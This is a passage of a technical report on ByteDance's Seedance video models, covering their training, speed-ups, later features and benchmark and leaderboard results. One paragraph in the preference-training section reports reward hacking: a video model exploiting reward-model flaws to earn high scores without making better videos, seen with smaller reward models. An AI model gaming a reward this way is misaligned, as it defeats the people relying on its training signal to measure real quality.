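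This kind of fine-tuning has to stop early. ByteDance Seed stopped "at an effective point" so that the model would still follow its prompts. The Seaweed-7B paper shows that too much fine-tuning made that model follow prompts less well and made its motion worse. ByteDance Seed fine-tuned Seaweed-7B on 700,000 videos and gave extra weight to the best 50,000. The corresponding numbers for Seedance 1.0 aren't public.

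After fine-tuning, the model went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce results that people prefer. Annotators compared videos made from the same prompt and picked the best and the worst on one quality, such as motion, as long as the best one was no worse in other respects. ByteDance Seed used these choices to train three reward models, which are networks that score videos.

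| Reward model | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Foundational | How well the video matches the text, and whether bodies and objects keep a stable structure |
| Motion | Freedom from visual errors, and how large and lively the movements are |
| Aesthetic | The look of selected still frames |

The motion score has to reward movement as well as penalise errors, because a model can avoid most errors by generating very little movement. In the 1.5 pro paper, ByteDance Seed reports that several leading models generated slow motion that looked stable but lifeless.

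The 1.0 paper gives no formula for training the reward models. A standard one appears in Ren, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-SD*, an earlier ByteDance paper on image models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(c, x_w) - r(c, x_l)\big).$$

Here $x_w$ is the preferred result for the prompt $c$, $x_l$ is the rejected one, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts the difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the reward model gives the preferred result a much higher score than the rejected one.

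ByteDance Seed improved the video model by having it generate videos during training and adjusting its weights to directly raise the reward models' combined score. Once a video was clear enough to judge, the model skipped the remaining noise-removal steps and predicted the finished version in one step, which the reward models then scored. ByteDance Seed repeated this process over several rounds, updating the reward models between rounds, and trained the refiner in a similar way.

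ByteDance Seed writes that direct reward maximisation worked better than the common alternatives DPO, PPO and GRPO, but it gives no numbers. A few months earlier, it had used DPO on Seaweed-7B and called the method highly effective at repairing motion and structure. Direct reward maximisation may be better, but the paper alone is weak evidence for that.

There is better evidence that preference training helps at all. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the fine-tuned Seedance 1.0 further, using reward models of five sizes, from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). People then compared the results with videos from the fine-tuned model and judged which matched the text better. The score is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons including ties. It rose from +28% with the smallest reward model to +49% with the largest. A score of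 +49% could mean 60 wins, 29 ties and 11 losses in 100 comparisons. For videos generated from a starting image, the score rose from +29% to +47%.

Those gains apply only to how well a video matches its text, not to motion or beauty. They also depend on the quality of the reward model. A video model can learn to exploit the flaws that any reward model has, earning high scores without making better videos. Wu and colleagues found signs of this with the smaller reward models. Late in training, the scores from those models became nearly uniform, which suggests the outputs were losing variety. The scores stayed more varied with the 26-billion-parameter model. ByteDance Seed doesn't give the sizes of its three reward models in the 1.0 paper, so the released version may have gained more or less than Wu and colleagues measured.

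### Fewer steps and faster generation

A model trained this far makes good videos, but slowly, because it needs many steps. Distillation speeds it up by training a "student" network to match the original "teacher" network's result in only a few steps.

ByteDance Seed began with a method from Hyper-SD, which divides the path from noise to picture into eight segments. Within each segment, the student learns to jump straight to a later point on the path and is trained to reach the same point from neighbouring starting points. The number of segments then falls to four, two and one, so the jumps get longer as the student improves. Short jumps are easier to learn, and errors are less likely to build up. On Seedance 1.0, this method alone made the network four times faster with competitive results.

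Long jumps tend to leave blur and other flaws, so ByteDance Seed used two more methods to reduce them. The first keeps the student's noise predictions close to the teacher's. The second adds a network that scores the student's videos, an approach adapted from *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025). That paper presents a model that runs only once to generate two seconds of 720p video in real time. Seedance 1.0 still uses several steps, and its scoring network was also trained on human preferences.

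The 1.0 paper doesn't give the final number of steps. ByteDance Seed reports that Seaweed-7B, which went through a similar process, needed about 24 network runs after the segment method and 8 after the adversarial training. The 8-run version had a win rate of 56% in human comparisons, against 58% for the original.

ByteDance Seed also found savings unrelated to steps. A slimmer decoder turned latents into pixels twice as fast, and combining small operations on the graphics processor increased the network's throughput by 15%. The team also stored numbers less precisely and skipped parts of the attention calculation that mattered little. Altogether, it reports a more than tenfold speed-up.

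Seedance 1.0 generates a 5-second 1080p clip in 41.4 seconds on an NVIDIA L20, a data-centre graphics processor, or about 8 seconds of computing for each second of video. Without the tenfold speed-up, the same clip would take about seven minutes.

The figure is inexact because ByteDance Seed doesn't say how many L20s it used. The same paper describes ways of splitting one video across several processors, so "NVIDIA-L20" may not mean a single card. It's also unclear whether the time includes rewriting the prompt. The Seaweed-7B paper gives more detail. Its time of 29.6 seconds per clip is for one H100, a much faster processor, and includes processing the text and decoding the video.

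ByteDance Seed also says Seedance 1.0 is much faster than its commercial rivals, but that comparison uses response times from each company's API, which depend on the hardware and how busy the service is, as well as on the model.

The paper makes two different claims about quality. In the introduction, it says the speed-up causes "no degradation in model performance", but in the section on distillation, it says the results are "comparable" to the original's on four qualities that experts judged. It gives no scores with either claim. A small loss like the one in Seaweed-7B would fit "comparable" but not "no degradation".

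ByteDance Seed reports a speed-up of more than ten times for version 1.5 pro as well. This probably compares 1.5 pro with its own unaccelerated form, not with version 1.0.

### Data sources, model size and total compute

The Seedance 1.0 paper is good evidence for the method because ByteDance Seed built the model, and several of the model's parts come from papers that explain them in more detail. It is also a usable source for how much computation it takes to generate a clip, but only under conditions that it partly describes. It gives far less information about what went into the training than the Seaweed-7B paper does.

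| | Seedance 1.0 | Seaweed-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the video | "Public and licensed repositories" | "Diverse sources" |
| Amount of video | Not given | About 100 million clips averaging 8 seconds |
| Model size | Not given | About 7 billion parameters |
| Total compute | "Thousands of GPUs", for an unstated time | 665,000 hours on H100 processors |

Seaweed-7B was trained on roughly 220,000 hours of video clips, which took about four weeks on 1,000 processors. These figures may not apply to Seedance 1.0, which could be several times larger. The two models have the same compression factors, and the Seedance 1.0 paper credits Seaweed-7B for its position codes and for ways of managing memory and spreading work across processors. However, these similarities don't establish Seedance 1.0's parameter count or training time.

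Neither paper names any of its video sources. ByteDance Seed describes its material as "ethically and legally sourced", but a "public" video may be one that anyone could watch but whose owner never agreed to its use in training. Film studios and creators can't tell from either paper whether ByteDance used their work.

The missing figures for model size and training compute matter more for predicting version 3.0. If ByteDance had published them for each version, readers could estimate how much of each improvement came from a better design and how much from a bigger model or longer training. Without them, even someone who knew the design of 3.0 in advance would have little basis for estimating how good it will be.

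## How later versions added sound, reference material and longer clips

ByteDance has published less about the design of each new version of Seedance, and doesn't seem to have published a technical paper on 2.5. It has been much more open about what each version accepts and produces.

| | 1.5 pro | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, starting image | Text, images, video, audio | Text, images, video, audio |
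| Length of one clip | Not given in the paper | 4–15 seconds | Up to 30 seconds |
| Images | Number not given | Up to 9 | Up to 30 |
| Video clips | – | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
| Audio clips | – | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |

### Generating sound and picture together

One way to add sound to a video is to generate the silent video first, then have a second model make a soundtrack for it. The second model can time a bang to match a closing door, but it can't change when the door closes. Speech is harder because the first model has to generate the lip movements before the speech audio exists.

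Seedance 1.5 pro generates sound and picture in the same run. ByteDance Seed describes the model as a diffusion transformer with two branches and a "cross-modal joint module" that lets them exchange information. The group based the network on the same Stable Diffusion 3 design as Seedance 1.0, with separate weights for each kind of token.

ByteDance Seed doesn't give the training objective for 1.5 pro. Extending the flow-matching formula for 1.0 to two streams would give something like this:

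$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\| v^V_\theta(z^V_t, z^A_t, t, c) - (\epsilon^V - x^V_0) \big\|^2 + \lambda \big\| v^A_\theta(z^V_t, z^A_t, t, c) - (\epsilon^A - x^A_0) \big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $V$ marks the picture, $A$ marks the sound, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of errors in the sound. Both predictions depend on both noisy latents. If lips and speech match in the training clips, the network can reduce its error on each by using the other. During generation, the model denoises the picture and sound together, so neither has to fit a finished version of the other.

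This only works if sound and picture are synchronized in the training clips. A dubbed film, for example, would teach the network that lips and words don't need to match. ByteDance Seed writes that its data pipeline prioritized clips whose sound and picture belonged together, and that its captions described both. It trained the network on a mixture of tasks: video with sound from text, video with sound from an image, and silent video from either. The silent tasks presumably let the group use good footage with a poor soundtrack.

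Lip movements need finer timing than the 1.0 latents seem to offer. Each latent frame in 1.0 covers four video frames, or a sixth of a second at 24 frames per second, and a consonant such as "p" can be shorter than that. If 1.5 pro compresses video in the same way, the 48 numbers at each latent position must also encode when the lips close within that interval. ByteDance hasn't published the compression factors for 1.5 pro or explained how it represents sound.

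After this training, ByteDance Seed fine-tuned the model on high-quality clips with sound and used reinforcement learning with reward models for motion, visual appearance and audio fidelity. Engineering changes made the reinforcement learning nearly three times faster. The resulting model can generate speech in several languages and Chinese dialects, including Sichuanese, Cantonese and Shanghainese. Version 2.0 still made errors in matching speech to the right person's mouth during conversations.

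### Reference material and editing in 2.0

Seedance 2.0 can combine text, images, video and audio in one request. In its April 2026 paper, ByteDance Seed gives native resolutions of 480p and 720p, along with the limits in the table above. The model produces two-channel sound and can generate background music, sound effects and a voice at the same time.

The user specifies in the prompt how to use each piece of reference material. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) includes a prompt for a 15-second film that takes the storyboard from the first image, the character from the second, the setting from the third and the props from the fourth. Users can also take a movement, camera path or visual effect from a reference clip, and a voice or rhythm from an audio file.

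In Seedance 1.0, a starting image is the first frame of the video, but a reference image in 2.0 may not match any frame. The model might have to show a character from behind when the only picture of her is a portrait, and it has to avoid confusing her with people in the other references. ByteDance hasn't explained how the network does this. It may convert each reference into tokens and include them in attention, as other models do.

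Users can also give 2.0 a finished video and ask for changes to a character, an action or part of the plot. ByteDance Seed distinguishes two ways to make a video longer. Continuation adds shots that carry on the story, while extension lengthens the existing footage forwards or backwards in time without a visible break. Both accept video from any source, and users can add a picture of a character to include in the new part.

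ByteDance Seed reported that Seedance 2.0 handled 20 of 22 combinations of task and input. The model could not edit the sound of an existing video or combine a person from a video with a separate audio reference.

### What ByteDance has disclosed about the 2.0 architecture

The 2.0 paper has no methods section. ByteDance Seed describes the network only as a "unified, highly efficient, and large-scale architecture" for generating sound and picture together. DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists the architecture, parameter count, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

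In the launch post, ByteDance Seed credits part of the improvement to "the efficiency of a sparse architecture". "Sparse" has two common meanings in AI. In sparse attention, each token exchanges information with only some of the others, which reduces computation on long clips. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only some of the network's weights, so a model can have many more parameters without needing much more computation per token. Either would fit the description "highly efficient", and ByteDance may have used both.

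Some pages about 2.0 give more technical detail than ByteDance has. A Hugging Face page, *Seedance 2.0 - Cinematic AI Video Generator*, describes the model as having a "Dual-branch DiT" (diffusion transformer) and a shared latent space for text, images and audio. The page links to a website outside ByteDance's domains. The dual-branch claim matches ByteDance's description of 1.5 pro, so whoever wrote the page may have copied the older design.

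Seedance 2.0 could still have two branches. ByteDance Seed called the 1.5 pro architecture "unified" even though it had two, so the same word in the 2.0 paper doesn't rule that out. But nothing ByteDance has published about 2.0 confirms it.

### Longer clips and timestamps in 2.5

The public evidence on how Seedance 2.5 works is a launch post with examples that ByteDance chose. ByteDance Seed doesn't explain in the post how it doubled the maximum clip length. The examples show what the model can do, but not how often it succeeds.

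In one example, a 30-second shot follows a singer from her dressing room, down a corridor and onto the stage. ByteDance Seed says the extra time allows for a short story with a beginning, a turning point and an end. An extension prompt specifies another 30 seconds with the same characters, visual style and sound effects as before, in which a boy runs through a train with a football, jumps out at a station and gets caught in the street.

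ByteDance says Seedance 2.5 generates a 30-second clip in a "single pass", meaning that the model generates the whole clip together instead of joining separate pieces. 字母AI's commentary *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026) attributes the 30 seconds to a single forward pass, which is one run of data through the network. Diffusion models normally run the network several times to generate a clip, and ByteDance hasn't claimed that 2.5 needs only one run. The separate reference limits in the 2.0 paper add up to 15. The commentary gives a total of 12, which could reflect a lower combined limit set by an app.

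The self-published article *字节跳动Seedance 2.5单次30秒+50路参考* (购机指南局, 2026) credits the newspaper STAR Market Daily with the claim that 2.5 has a mode for producing up to 180 seconds at once. The article is a weak source, but the claim may be partly right, because ByteDance Seed also writes that users can output several minutes "at once". An app may run the extensions automatically and return the joined clips in answer to one request. NeuronFeed's figure of 180 seconds would then be right for the app, but not for a single pass.

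Timestamps in a prompt give users more control over when things happen in a clip. A Peking opera prompt in the launch post assigns a close-up of one actor to seconds 0–5, a second actor's sleeve movements to seconds 6–10 and a fight to seconds 11–20. After generation, users can change a character, action or plot element in a chosen part of the clip. ByteDance's examples also include replacing a green-screen background and giving a breakfast scene a new camera path while keeping the people and actions the same.

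ByteDance Seed says the timestamp control covers sound as well as picture. If that includes editing the sound of an uploaded video, it would fill one of the two gaps in 2.0. In ByteDance's tests of 2.0, every model sometimes changed areas it should have left alone. 字母AI says 2.5 leaves everything outside the edited area untouched, but ByteDance promises only "more precise and stable" editing in its launch post.

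Limits also depend on where people use the model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that offers Seedance 2.5 to developers, lists 480p and 720p output at 24 frames per second. It allows up to 10 reference audio clips with a total length of 30 seconds. If all ten are used, they average three seconds each, which may be enough to copy a voice but is too short for full songs. Cloudflare's version can also work from audio alone and set the video's length automatically.

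### Why longer clips need so much more computation

Take a clip of 1280 × 720 pixels at 24 frames per second, and assume that 2.5 compresses video as 1.0 does. (ByteDance hasn't confirmed this.) A 15-second clip then has 91 latent frames and a 30-second clip has 181, with 3,600 positions in each:

$$91 \times 3{,}600 = 327{,}600, \qquad 181 \times 3{,}600 = 651{,}600.$$

Doubling the length almost exactly doubles the number of positions. The work of full attention grows with the square of that number:

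$$\left(\frac{651{,}600}{327{,}600}\right)^2 \approx 3.96.$$

The rest of a transformer layer handles each token separately, so that part of the work only doubles. But attention dominates at these lengths. In a standard layer that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, it would account for about 93% of the work on the 15-second clip. Doubling the clip would multiply the total by about 3.8. (The true width of Seedance's layers isn't public.)

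Reference material may add to this. If the network turned each 720p reference image into 3,600 tokens, 30 images would add 108,000 tokens, nearly as many as a five-second clip. Ten reference videos could add far more, which may be one reason for limiting their number.

The restricted attention in Seedance 1.0 reduces the computation needed for long clips, but computation still grows faster than clip length. Doubling the number of frames doubles the computation in the spatial layers and roughly quadruples it in the temporal layers, because the temporal layers' windows limit the picture area but not the time span.

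A model also has to limit attention in time, for example to the nearest five seconds, to make computation grow in proportion to the video's length. But if a character leaves the picture for ten seconds, the frames where she returns can't attend directly to the frames where she appeared earlier. Information about her face has to pass through the frames in between, where she doesn't appear, or come from a reference image.

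Generating a video in stages can also reduce the work. The table compares several ways to make the same 30 seconds of video by counting the pairs in one full-attention layer during one noise-removal step.

| Method | Pairs, in billions | Compared with one run |
|---|---|---|
| One 30-second run | 425 | 100% |
| Two 15-second runs with no connection | 215 | 51% |
| Two runs, the second using the last 5 seconds of the first | 294 | 69% |
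| Two runs, the second processing the whole first clip again | 532 | 125% |
| Two runs, the second reusing stored results from the whole first clip | 318 | 75% |

Extension therefore saves work only if the model leaves out part of the earlier video or avoids processing it again. The method in the last row stores two sets of intermediate results for each earlier token, called keys and values. The model can use this store, known as a KV cache, to process new tokens without recalculating the old ones. This requires earlier frames to be independent of later ones, so the model has to be autoregressive, meaning that it generates the video in order.

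The cache saves computation but uses a lot of memory. For example, in a model with 40 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the keys and values for a 30-second 720p clip would take up about 427 gigabytes. Three minutes would need more than 2.5 terabytes. This is why a model can't simply keep the keys and values for everything it has generated.

Researchers have worked on this problem throughout 2026. *ReelCache* (2026) presents a system that compresses and manages the cache for videos made over several rounds, as when a clip is extended repeatedly. *Focused Forcing* (2026) selects which stored keys and values the model uses based on the content of each earlier frame. *Motion-Aware Caching for Efficient Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) uses motion to guide what a model stores and reuses. There is no evidence that ByteDance uses any of these methods in Seedance.

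The 2025 paper by Guo and colleagues, from which Seedance 1.0 took part of its position coding, describes a way to combine the two approaches. During training, each shot gets its own noise level. A finished shot can then be treated as a shot with no noise, so one network can generate several shots together or add a new shot to finished ones. A model trained this way could support both the single-pass clips and the extensions in 2.5, though ByteDance hasn't said that it used this method.

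### How errors build up across extensions

An extension starts from video that the model generated, including any mistakes in it. If the last frames are slightly too red or a face has begun to change, the model treats these flaws as part of the scene and may add new ones. It may also handle flawed footage badly if it learned to extend real clips, because those clips rarely contain such flaws.

ByteDance Seed found signs of this in 2.0. Continuations sometimes shifted in colour, left out a character or produced a second copy of one. Extension was the model's weakest reference task. The tests don't show whether these faults grew over several rounds, but each would be hard to undo once the next clip had started from the faulty footage.

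Longer single passes help because they reduce the number of joins. Suppose, as an illustration, that a character's face has a 95% chance of staying consistent across each join, and that the joins are independent. A three-minute video made from 15-second clips has 11 joins, so the face would stay consistent throughout 57% of videos. With 30-second clips there are five joins, and the figure rises to 77%. Real errors are probably not independent, since a face that has already changed a little is likely to change more.

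A single pass also lets the model generate the beginning and end together. If a story ends with a woman finding her keys in a coat, the model can put the coat in the opening shot. Extending a finished clip can't add the coat to its opening. This is probably why ByteDance presents 30 seconds as an advance in storytelling even though 2.0 could already extend its clips.

Users can limit the build-up by supplying the original character images again in every round, so that the model doesn't have to work from its own earlier copy of a face. Developers can also train a model on its own imperfect output so that it learns to correct mistakes. ByteDance Seed writes that 2.5 keeps characters, surroundings and pacing consistent throughout extension, but it gives no measurements by number of rounds and doesn't explain what it changed.

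### Physical realism and world models

ByteDance has described its general aims for Seedance, but those aims don't specify what version 3.0 will do. The longer clips and extra references in 2.5 don't establish that 3.0 will increase those limits again.

ByteDance Seed's stated aims have also shifted. In February, it planned to work on "deep alignment between large models and human feedback". In the April paper, it instead wrote of closer alignment with "the physical world", through more accurate modelling of movement and physical rules. The July post on 2.5 adds more coherent storytelling and easier editing. ByteDance Seed also acknowledges there that complex motion and scenes with several interacting subjects still need work. Better physics is therefore a plausible priority for the next model, though almost any developer of video models would name the same aim.

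Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, has a more ambitious use in mind. He told Caixin in June that film and short dramas were a small use of AI video, and that Seedance was really a basis for building world models. A world model predicts how a situation will change, usually in response to an action. A robot could use one to estimate what will happen if it pulls a cup by the handle, before it touches the cup. In its simplest form, the model learns

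$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

the probability of the next state $s_{t+1}$, given the current state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$.

A video model has to learn some of the same things as a world model, because cups fall and doors swing in its training clips. But Seedance receives its instructions before it starts and works on the whole clip at once. A world model has to respond to actions as they arrive, so it needs to generate video in order and quickly, which makes the research on autoregressive video relevant here too. It also has to predict correctly what would happen, whereas a film scene only has to look convincing.

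ByteDance already promotes Seedance 2.5 for some work of this kind. ByteDance Seed describes using it to generate training video for robots and footage of rare weather and traffic conditions for testing self-driving cars. These uses need believable footage, but they don't need a model that reacts while the robot or car is moving.

There has been one report of a faster system. *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in September about a model based on Seedance for PICO headsets. The model would run in the cloud with a delay of roughly 50 milliseconds, little more than one frame at 24 frames per second. Seedance 1.0 needed about eight seconds of computing for each second of 1080p video on the hardware in its paper.

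Seedance Space, the headset model that ByteDance launched on 2 December, may or may not come from that project. The model concentrates detail in the centre of the view. According to Lignel, ByteDance hasn't published the model's frame rate or maximum clip length, or said whether it runs on the headset or on a server. 李 (2026) reported in *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space* that presenters at the launch used a 20-minute film as their example. If Seedance Space has the same 30-second limit as Seedance 2.5, a film of that length would take at least 40 generations.

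## How well the current models do in ratings, votes and independent tests

Seedance 2.0 led blind public votes in the spring of 2026. By 1 December, models from Google and Kuaishou, which makes the Kling models, had passed both 2.0 and 2.5, mostly by small margins. The most detailed scores for any version come from ByteDance's paper on 2.0. ByteDance Seed gave no test scores in its launch post on 2.5, so the evidence on that version comes from voters, academics and journalists.

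### ByteDance's expert ratings

ByteDance Seed tested Seedance 2.0 on SeedVideoBench 2.0, a benchmark it designed with experts from the media industry. People from advertising and game production rated subjective qualities, such as storytelling and visual style, in blind reviews. Software measured more objective ones, such as motion stability. The group's description of the benchmark doesn't include the number of experts.

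Scores run from 1 to 5. ByteDance Seed counts a clip as usable at 3 or more, satisfying at 4 or more and delightful at 5. In text-to-video, Seedance 2.0 had the highest average on all six qualities.

| Quality | Seedance 2.0 | Best rival | Seedance 1.5 pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 (Kling 3.0) | 2.39 |
| Following the prompt: picture | 3.43 | 2.81 (Sora 2 Pro) | 2.59 |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 (Kling 3.0) | 3.19 |
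| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.76 (Sora 2 Pro) | 2.88 |
| Match of sound and picture | 3.75 | 2.78 (Kling 3.0) | 2.91 |
| Following the prompt: sound | 3.56 | 2.92 (Sora 2 Pro) | 2.69 |

Google's Veo 3.1 scored 2.73 for motion and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro scored 2.69. Seedance 2.0 got a 4 or 5 for motion on 67.18% of its clips, compared with 28.22% for Kling 3.0.

The experts probably rated 326 clips from each Seedance and Kling model, because every picture percentage for those models matches a whole number of clips out of 326. The same calculation gives 315 clips for Sora 2 Pro and 289 for Veo 3.1. Those two services may have refused some prompts, in which case ByteDance compared the models on slightly different sets.

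With 326 clips, the sampling error on a figure like 67.18% is about 5 percentage points either way, much smaller than the 39-point gap to Kling 3.0. Sampling error also explains why 2.0 trails its predecessor, 1.5 pro, on only one measure in the overall results. Experts found the aesthetics usable in 96.32% of clips from 2.0 and 96.93% from 1.5 pro, a difference of two clips.

The results for single categories are much less reliable. The 30 picture categories have about eleven clips each on average, so rating one clip two points lower would reduce a category's score by almost 0.2. Seedance 2.0 came first or tied for first on motion in all 30 categories. It did worse at following prompts for surreal motion (2.71) and for animals or objects that move like people (2.86). Sora 2 Pro beat it on abstract prompts, 4.17 to 3.86, and on framing, 3.50 to 3.13.

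The share of clips ready for a film was lower than the 67% that satisfied the experts on motion, because only 51% satisfied them on following the prompt and 62% on aesthetics. If the three qualities were unrelated, about 21% of clips would satisfy the experts on all three. If the same clips tended to do well on everything, the share could be as high as 51%. Requiring good sound as well would lower the share further.

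ByteDance chose the prompts and the categories, which could favour its own model. For example, four of the 17 sound categories test Chinese speech or opera. But language alone can't explain the lead, because Kling is Chinese too and Seedance 2.0 got its best sound-quality score, 4.17, for English.

The lead was smaller when the models started from an image. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.35 for motion, against 2.80 for Kling 3.0. It scored 3.31 for keeping the people and objects in the image intact, against 3.18 for Kling 3.0.

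ByteDance Seed also asked evaluators to tell 2.0's clips from real footage. It used the results to adjust the model's visual style but doesn't report a success rate in its description of the test. For *TREND-10K*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had more than 180 students rate 10,000 videos, partly on how artificial each one looked. At least 15 people rated each video. Seedance made some of the clips, but the study was meant to develop software that predicts such ratings, not to compare video generators. It is still unknown how often viewers mistake a Seedance clip for real footage.

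### Known faults

In its paper on Seedance 2.0, ByteDance Seed lists small deformations, implausible motion in unusual cases, fine visual noise and distorted sound as problems. When given reference material, the model had trouble keeping several characters consistent, reproducing text accurately and making complex edits. Chinese dialects, a feature ByteDance promotes, had the lowest scores of any category for sound quality (2.82) and for following the sound prompt (2.91).

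Seedance 2.5 has improved on some of this, but early testers still found problems. In *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？*, the Chinese business outlet AIX财经 (2026) tried the model within two days of its launch and found the clips longer and steadier but the details still lacking.

In *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？我们帮你测完了*, a November test of Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0, the technology outlet 光锥智能 (2026) described creators' complaints about AI video in general. Creators say that a character's face changes from one shot to the next, noodles turn unnaturally when lifted with chopsticks, and the Chinese characters on signs are gibberish. These complaints aren't specific to Seedance, but they resemble the faults ByteDance listed for version 2.0.

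One of 光锥智能's test prompts was a kung fu fight in an office, with a thrown stack of folders and paper flying everywhere. Fights are hard because a model that handles physics badly produces blows that seem to have no force. The same prompt would be a good first test of version 3.0, because ByteDance has said it wants to improve physical realism and viewers can judge a punch by eye.

光锥智能 also considered speed and failed attempts, and judged which model most reliably delivers a usable video. This test is closer to what a working filmmaker needs than a vote between two finished clips. A filmmaker needs three attempts on average to get a usable clip if a third of clips are good enough, but only one and a half if two-thirds are.

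### How blind votes become a score

Arena (2026), a site that researchers from UC Berkeley created, shows users two videos from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into an Elo-style score for each model. If model A has score $R_A$ and model B has score $R_B$, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

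Only the gap matters. Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, whether both have 1,000 points or 1,500.

On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 had 1450 points in text-to-video and Veo 3.1 was second with 1371, according to the tables that ByteDance Seed copied from the site. The gap of 79 points gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-79/400}} \approx 0.61,$$

so voters would have preferred Seedance in about 61 of 100 comparisons. In image-to-video, its lead over xAI's Grok Imagine Video was 29 points, or an expected win rate of about 54%. Even as the clear leader, Seedance 2.0 would have lost about four in ten comparisons with the runner-up.

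Each score also has a margin of error because it comes from a limited number of votes. In text-to-video, Seedance had 2,702 votes and a margin of 15 points either way, and Veo's margin was 16 points. If the two errors were independent, the gap was probably between 57 and 101 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 58% to 64%.

Arena also gives the range of ranks that a model could plausibly hold, given these margins. For Seedance 2.0, the range was first to first, so its first place was statistically secure. Arena's voters only say which clip they prefer overall, so the range doesn't show that the model was best at motion, sound and everything else. ByteDance Seed nevertheless took it as a sign of top performance "across evaluation dimensions".

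### How the rankings changed during 2026

Seedance 2.0's lead shrank within weeks. On 12 May, Arena rated it at 1457 points, 22 ahead of Alibaba's best model. With a lead of that size, Seedance would win 53% of comparisons between the two.

In June, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 were tied at 1211 on the *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from Artificial Analysis, another ranking site. In comparisons without sound, HappyHorse led by 84 points, an expected win rate of 62%. Seedance's sound seems to have made up for pictures that were weaker than HappyHorse's.

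Google took first place on Arena in the summer. DeepLearning.AI's *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* lists Gemini Omni Flash at 1527 points for video generation. Seedance 2.0 still led in video editing, with 1377 points to Google's 1347. Google's own raters had ranked Omni Flash first for editing in a test with 504 examples. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Google may have compared different rivals. However, Google and ByteDance each ranked first in their own tests.

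In image-to-video, Seedance 2.0 kept a narrow lead for longer on Artificial Analysis. In August it ranked first on the site's *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, with 1191 points against 1184 for MiniMax H3 and 1182 for Gemini Omni Flash. The margins of error were 7 to 9 points, so the true leader could have been any of the three.

Two stronger rivals arrived in the autumn. According to 光锥智能, Kling 4.0 became fully available on 15 October, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on both of Arena's video generation boards on 5 November. These are the 1 December scores from Arena's text-to-video board and its image-to-video board:

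| Model | Company | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | 1541 | 1510 |
| Kling 4.0 | Kuaishou | 1505 | 1498 |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 1487 | 1495 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | xAI | 1487 | 1453 |
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1480 | 1479 |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 1476 | 1483 |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | 1456 | 1495 |

Given its lead in the ratings, Google's model should beat Seedance 2.5 in about 58% of text-to-video comparisons but only 52% of image-to-video comparisons. Kling 4.0 is 18 points ahead of Seedance 2.5 in text-to-video and 3 points ahead in image-to-video, which is close to a tie. MiniMax H3 has the same image-to-video score as Seedance 2.5, and its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it.

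Seedance 2.0 gained 30 points in text-to-video between April and December while falling from first place to seventh. The entry has the same name and resolution in both tables, so the model probably didn't improve. Scores shift as new models join and voters see different pairings, so an old score is a poor target for version 3.0. Only score gaps between models on the same board and day are worth comparing.

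### The small gap between 2.0 and 2.5

Voters see almost no difference in quality between the two latest versions. On Arena, 2.5 leads 2.0 by 7 points in text-to-video and 16 in image-to-video, giving it expected win rates of 51% and 52%. Arena gave 2.0 a margin of error of 9 points in May, so the text-to-video gap could easily be chance. Two weeks before the December table, IT Home (2026) reported the reverse order in *AI大模型周榜*, with 2.0 sixth and 2.5 seventh, and noted that gaps within the margin of error count as ties.

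In late October, Seedance 2.5 scored 1138 and Seedance 2.0 scored 1121 in image-to-video on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*. The 17-point gap is within the margins of error, but Arena shows a 16-point gap with different voters, so 2.5 is probably a little better. Seedance 2.5 was also nearly tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis list with MiniMax H3, FLUX 3 Max, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and two others. Kling 4.0 wasn't on the list.

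The main advances in 2.5 were longer clips, more reference material and better editing. In text-to-video votes the model gets no reference material, and in image-to-video votes it starts from one picture, so neither tests whether it can handle 30 reference images or extend a scene for three minutes. A filmmaker might find 2.5 far more useful than 2.0 even though voters can hardly tell their clips apart.

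Both versions also appear on Arena at 720p, so votes there can't reflect the 4K edition of 2.5. They might not reflect the main improvement in 3.0 either, if that improvement is higher resolution.

Ratings may also depend on who votes. Anyone can vote on Arena, but for videos with sound, Artificial Analysis now uses only evaluators it has vetted. Between its August and late October leaderboards, MiniMax H3, HappyHorse 1.1 and Grok Imagine Video 1.5 each dropped by 44 or 45 points, which looks like a change of scale, while Seedance 2.0 dropped by 70. The extra 25 points or so could be partly chance, but the new evaluators may also like Seedance less than the earlier voters did.

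### Where experts and voters disagree

ByteDance's expert ratings and the public votes from the first half of 2026 covered many of the same models. The table compares each model's simple average across the six text-to-video qualities in SeedVideoBench with its June score from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Average expert rating | Score from votes |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.63 | 1211 |
| Kling 3.0 | 2.88 | 1093 |
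| Sora 2 Pro | 2.78 | 1072 |
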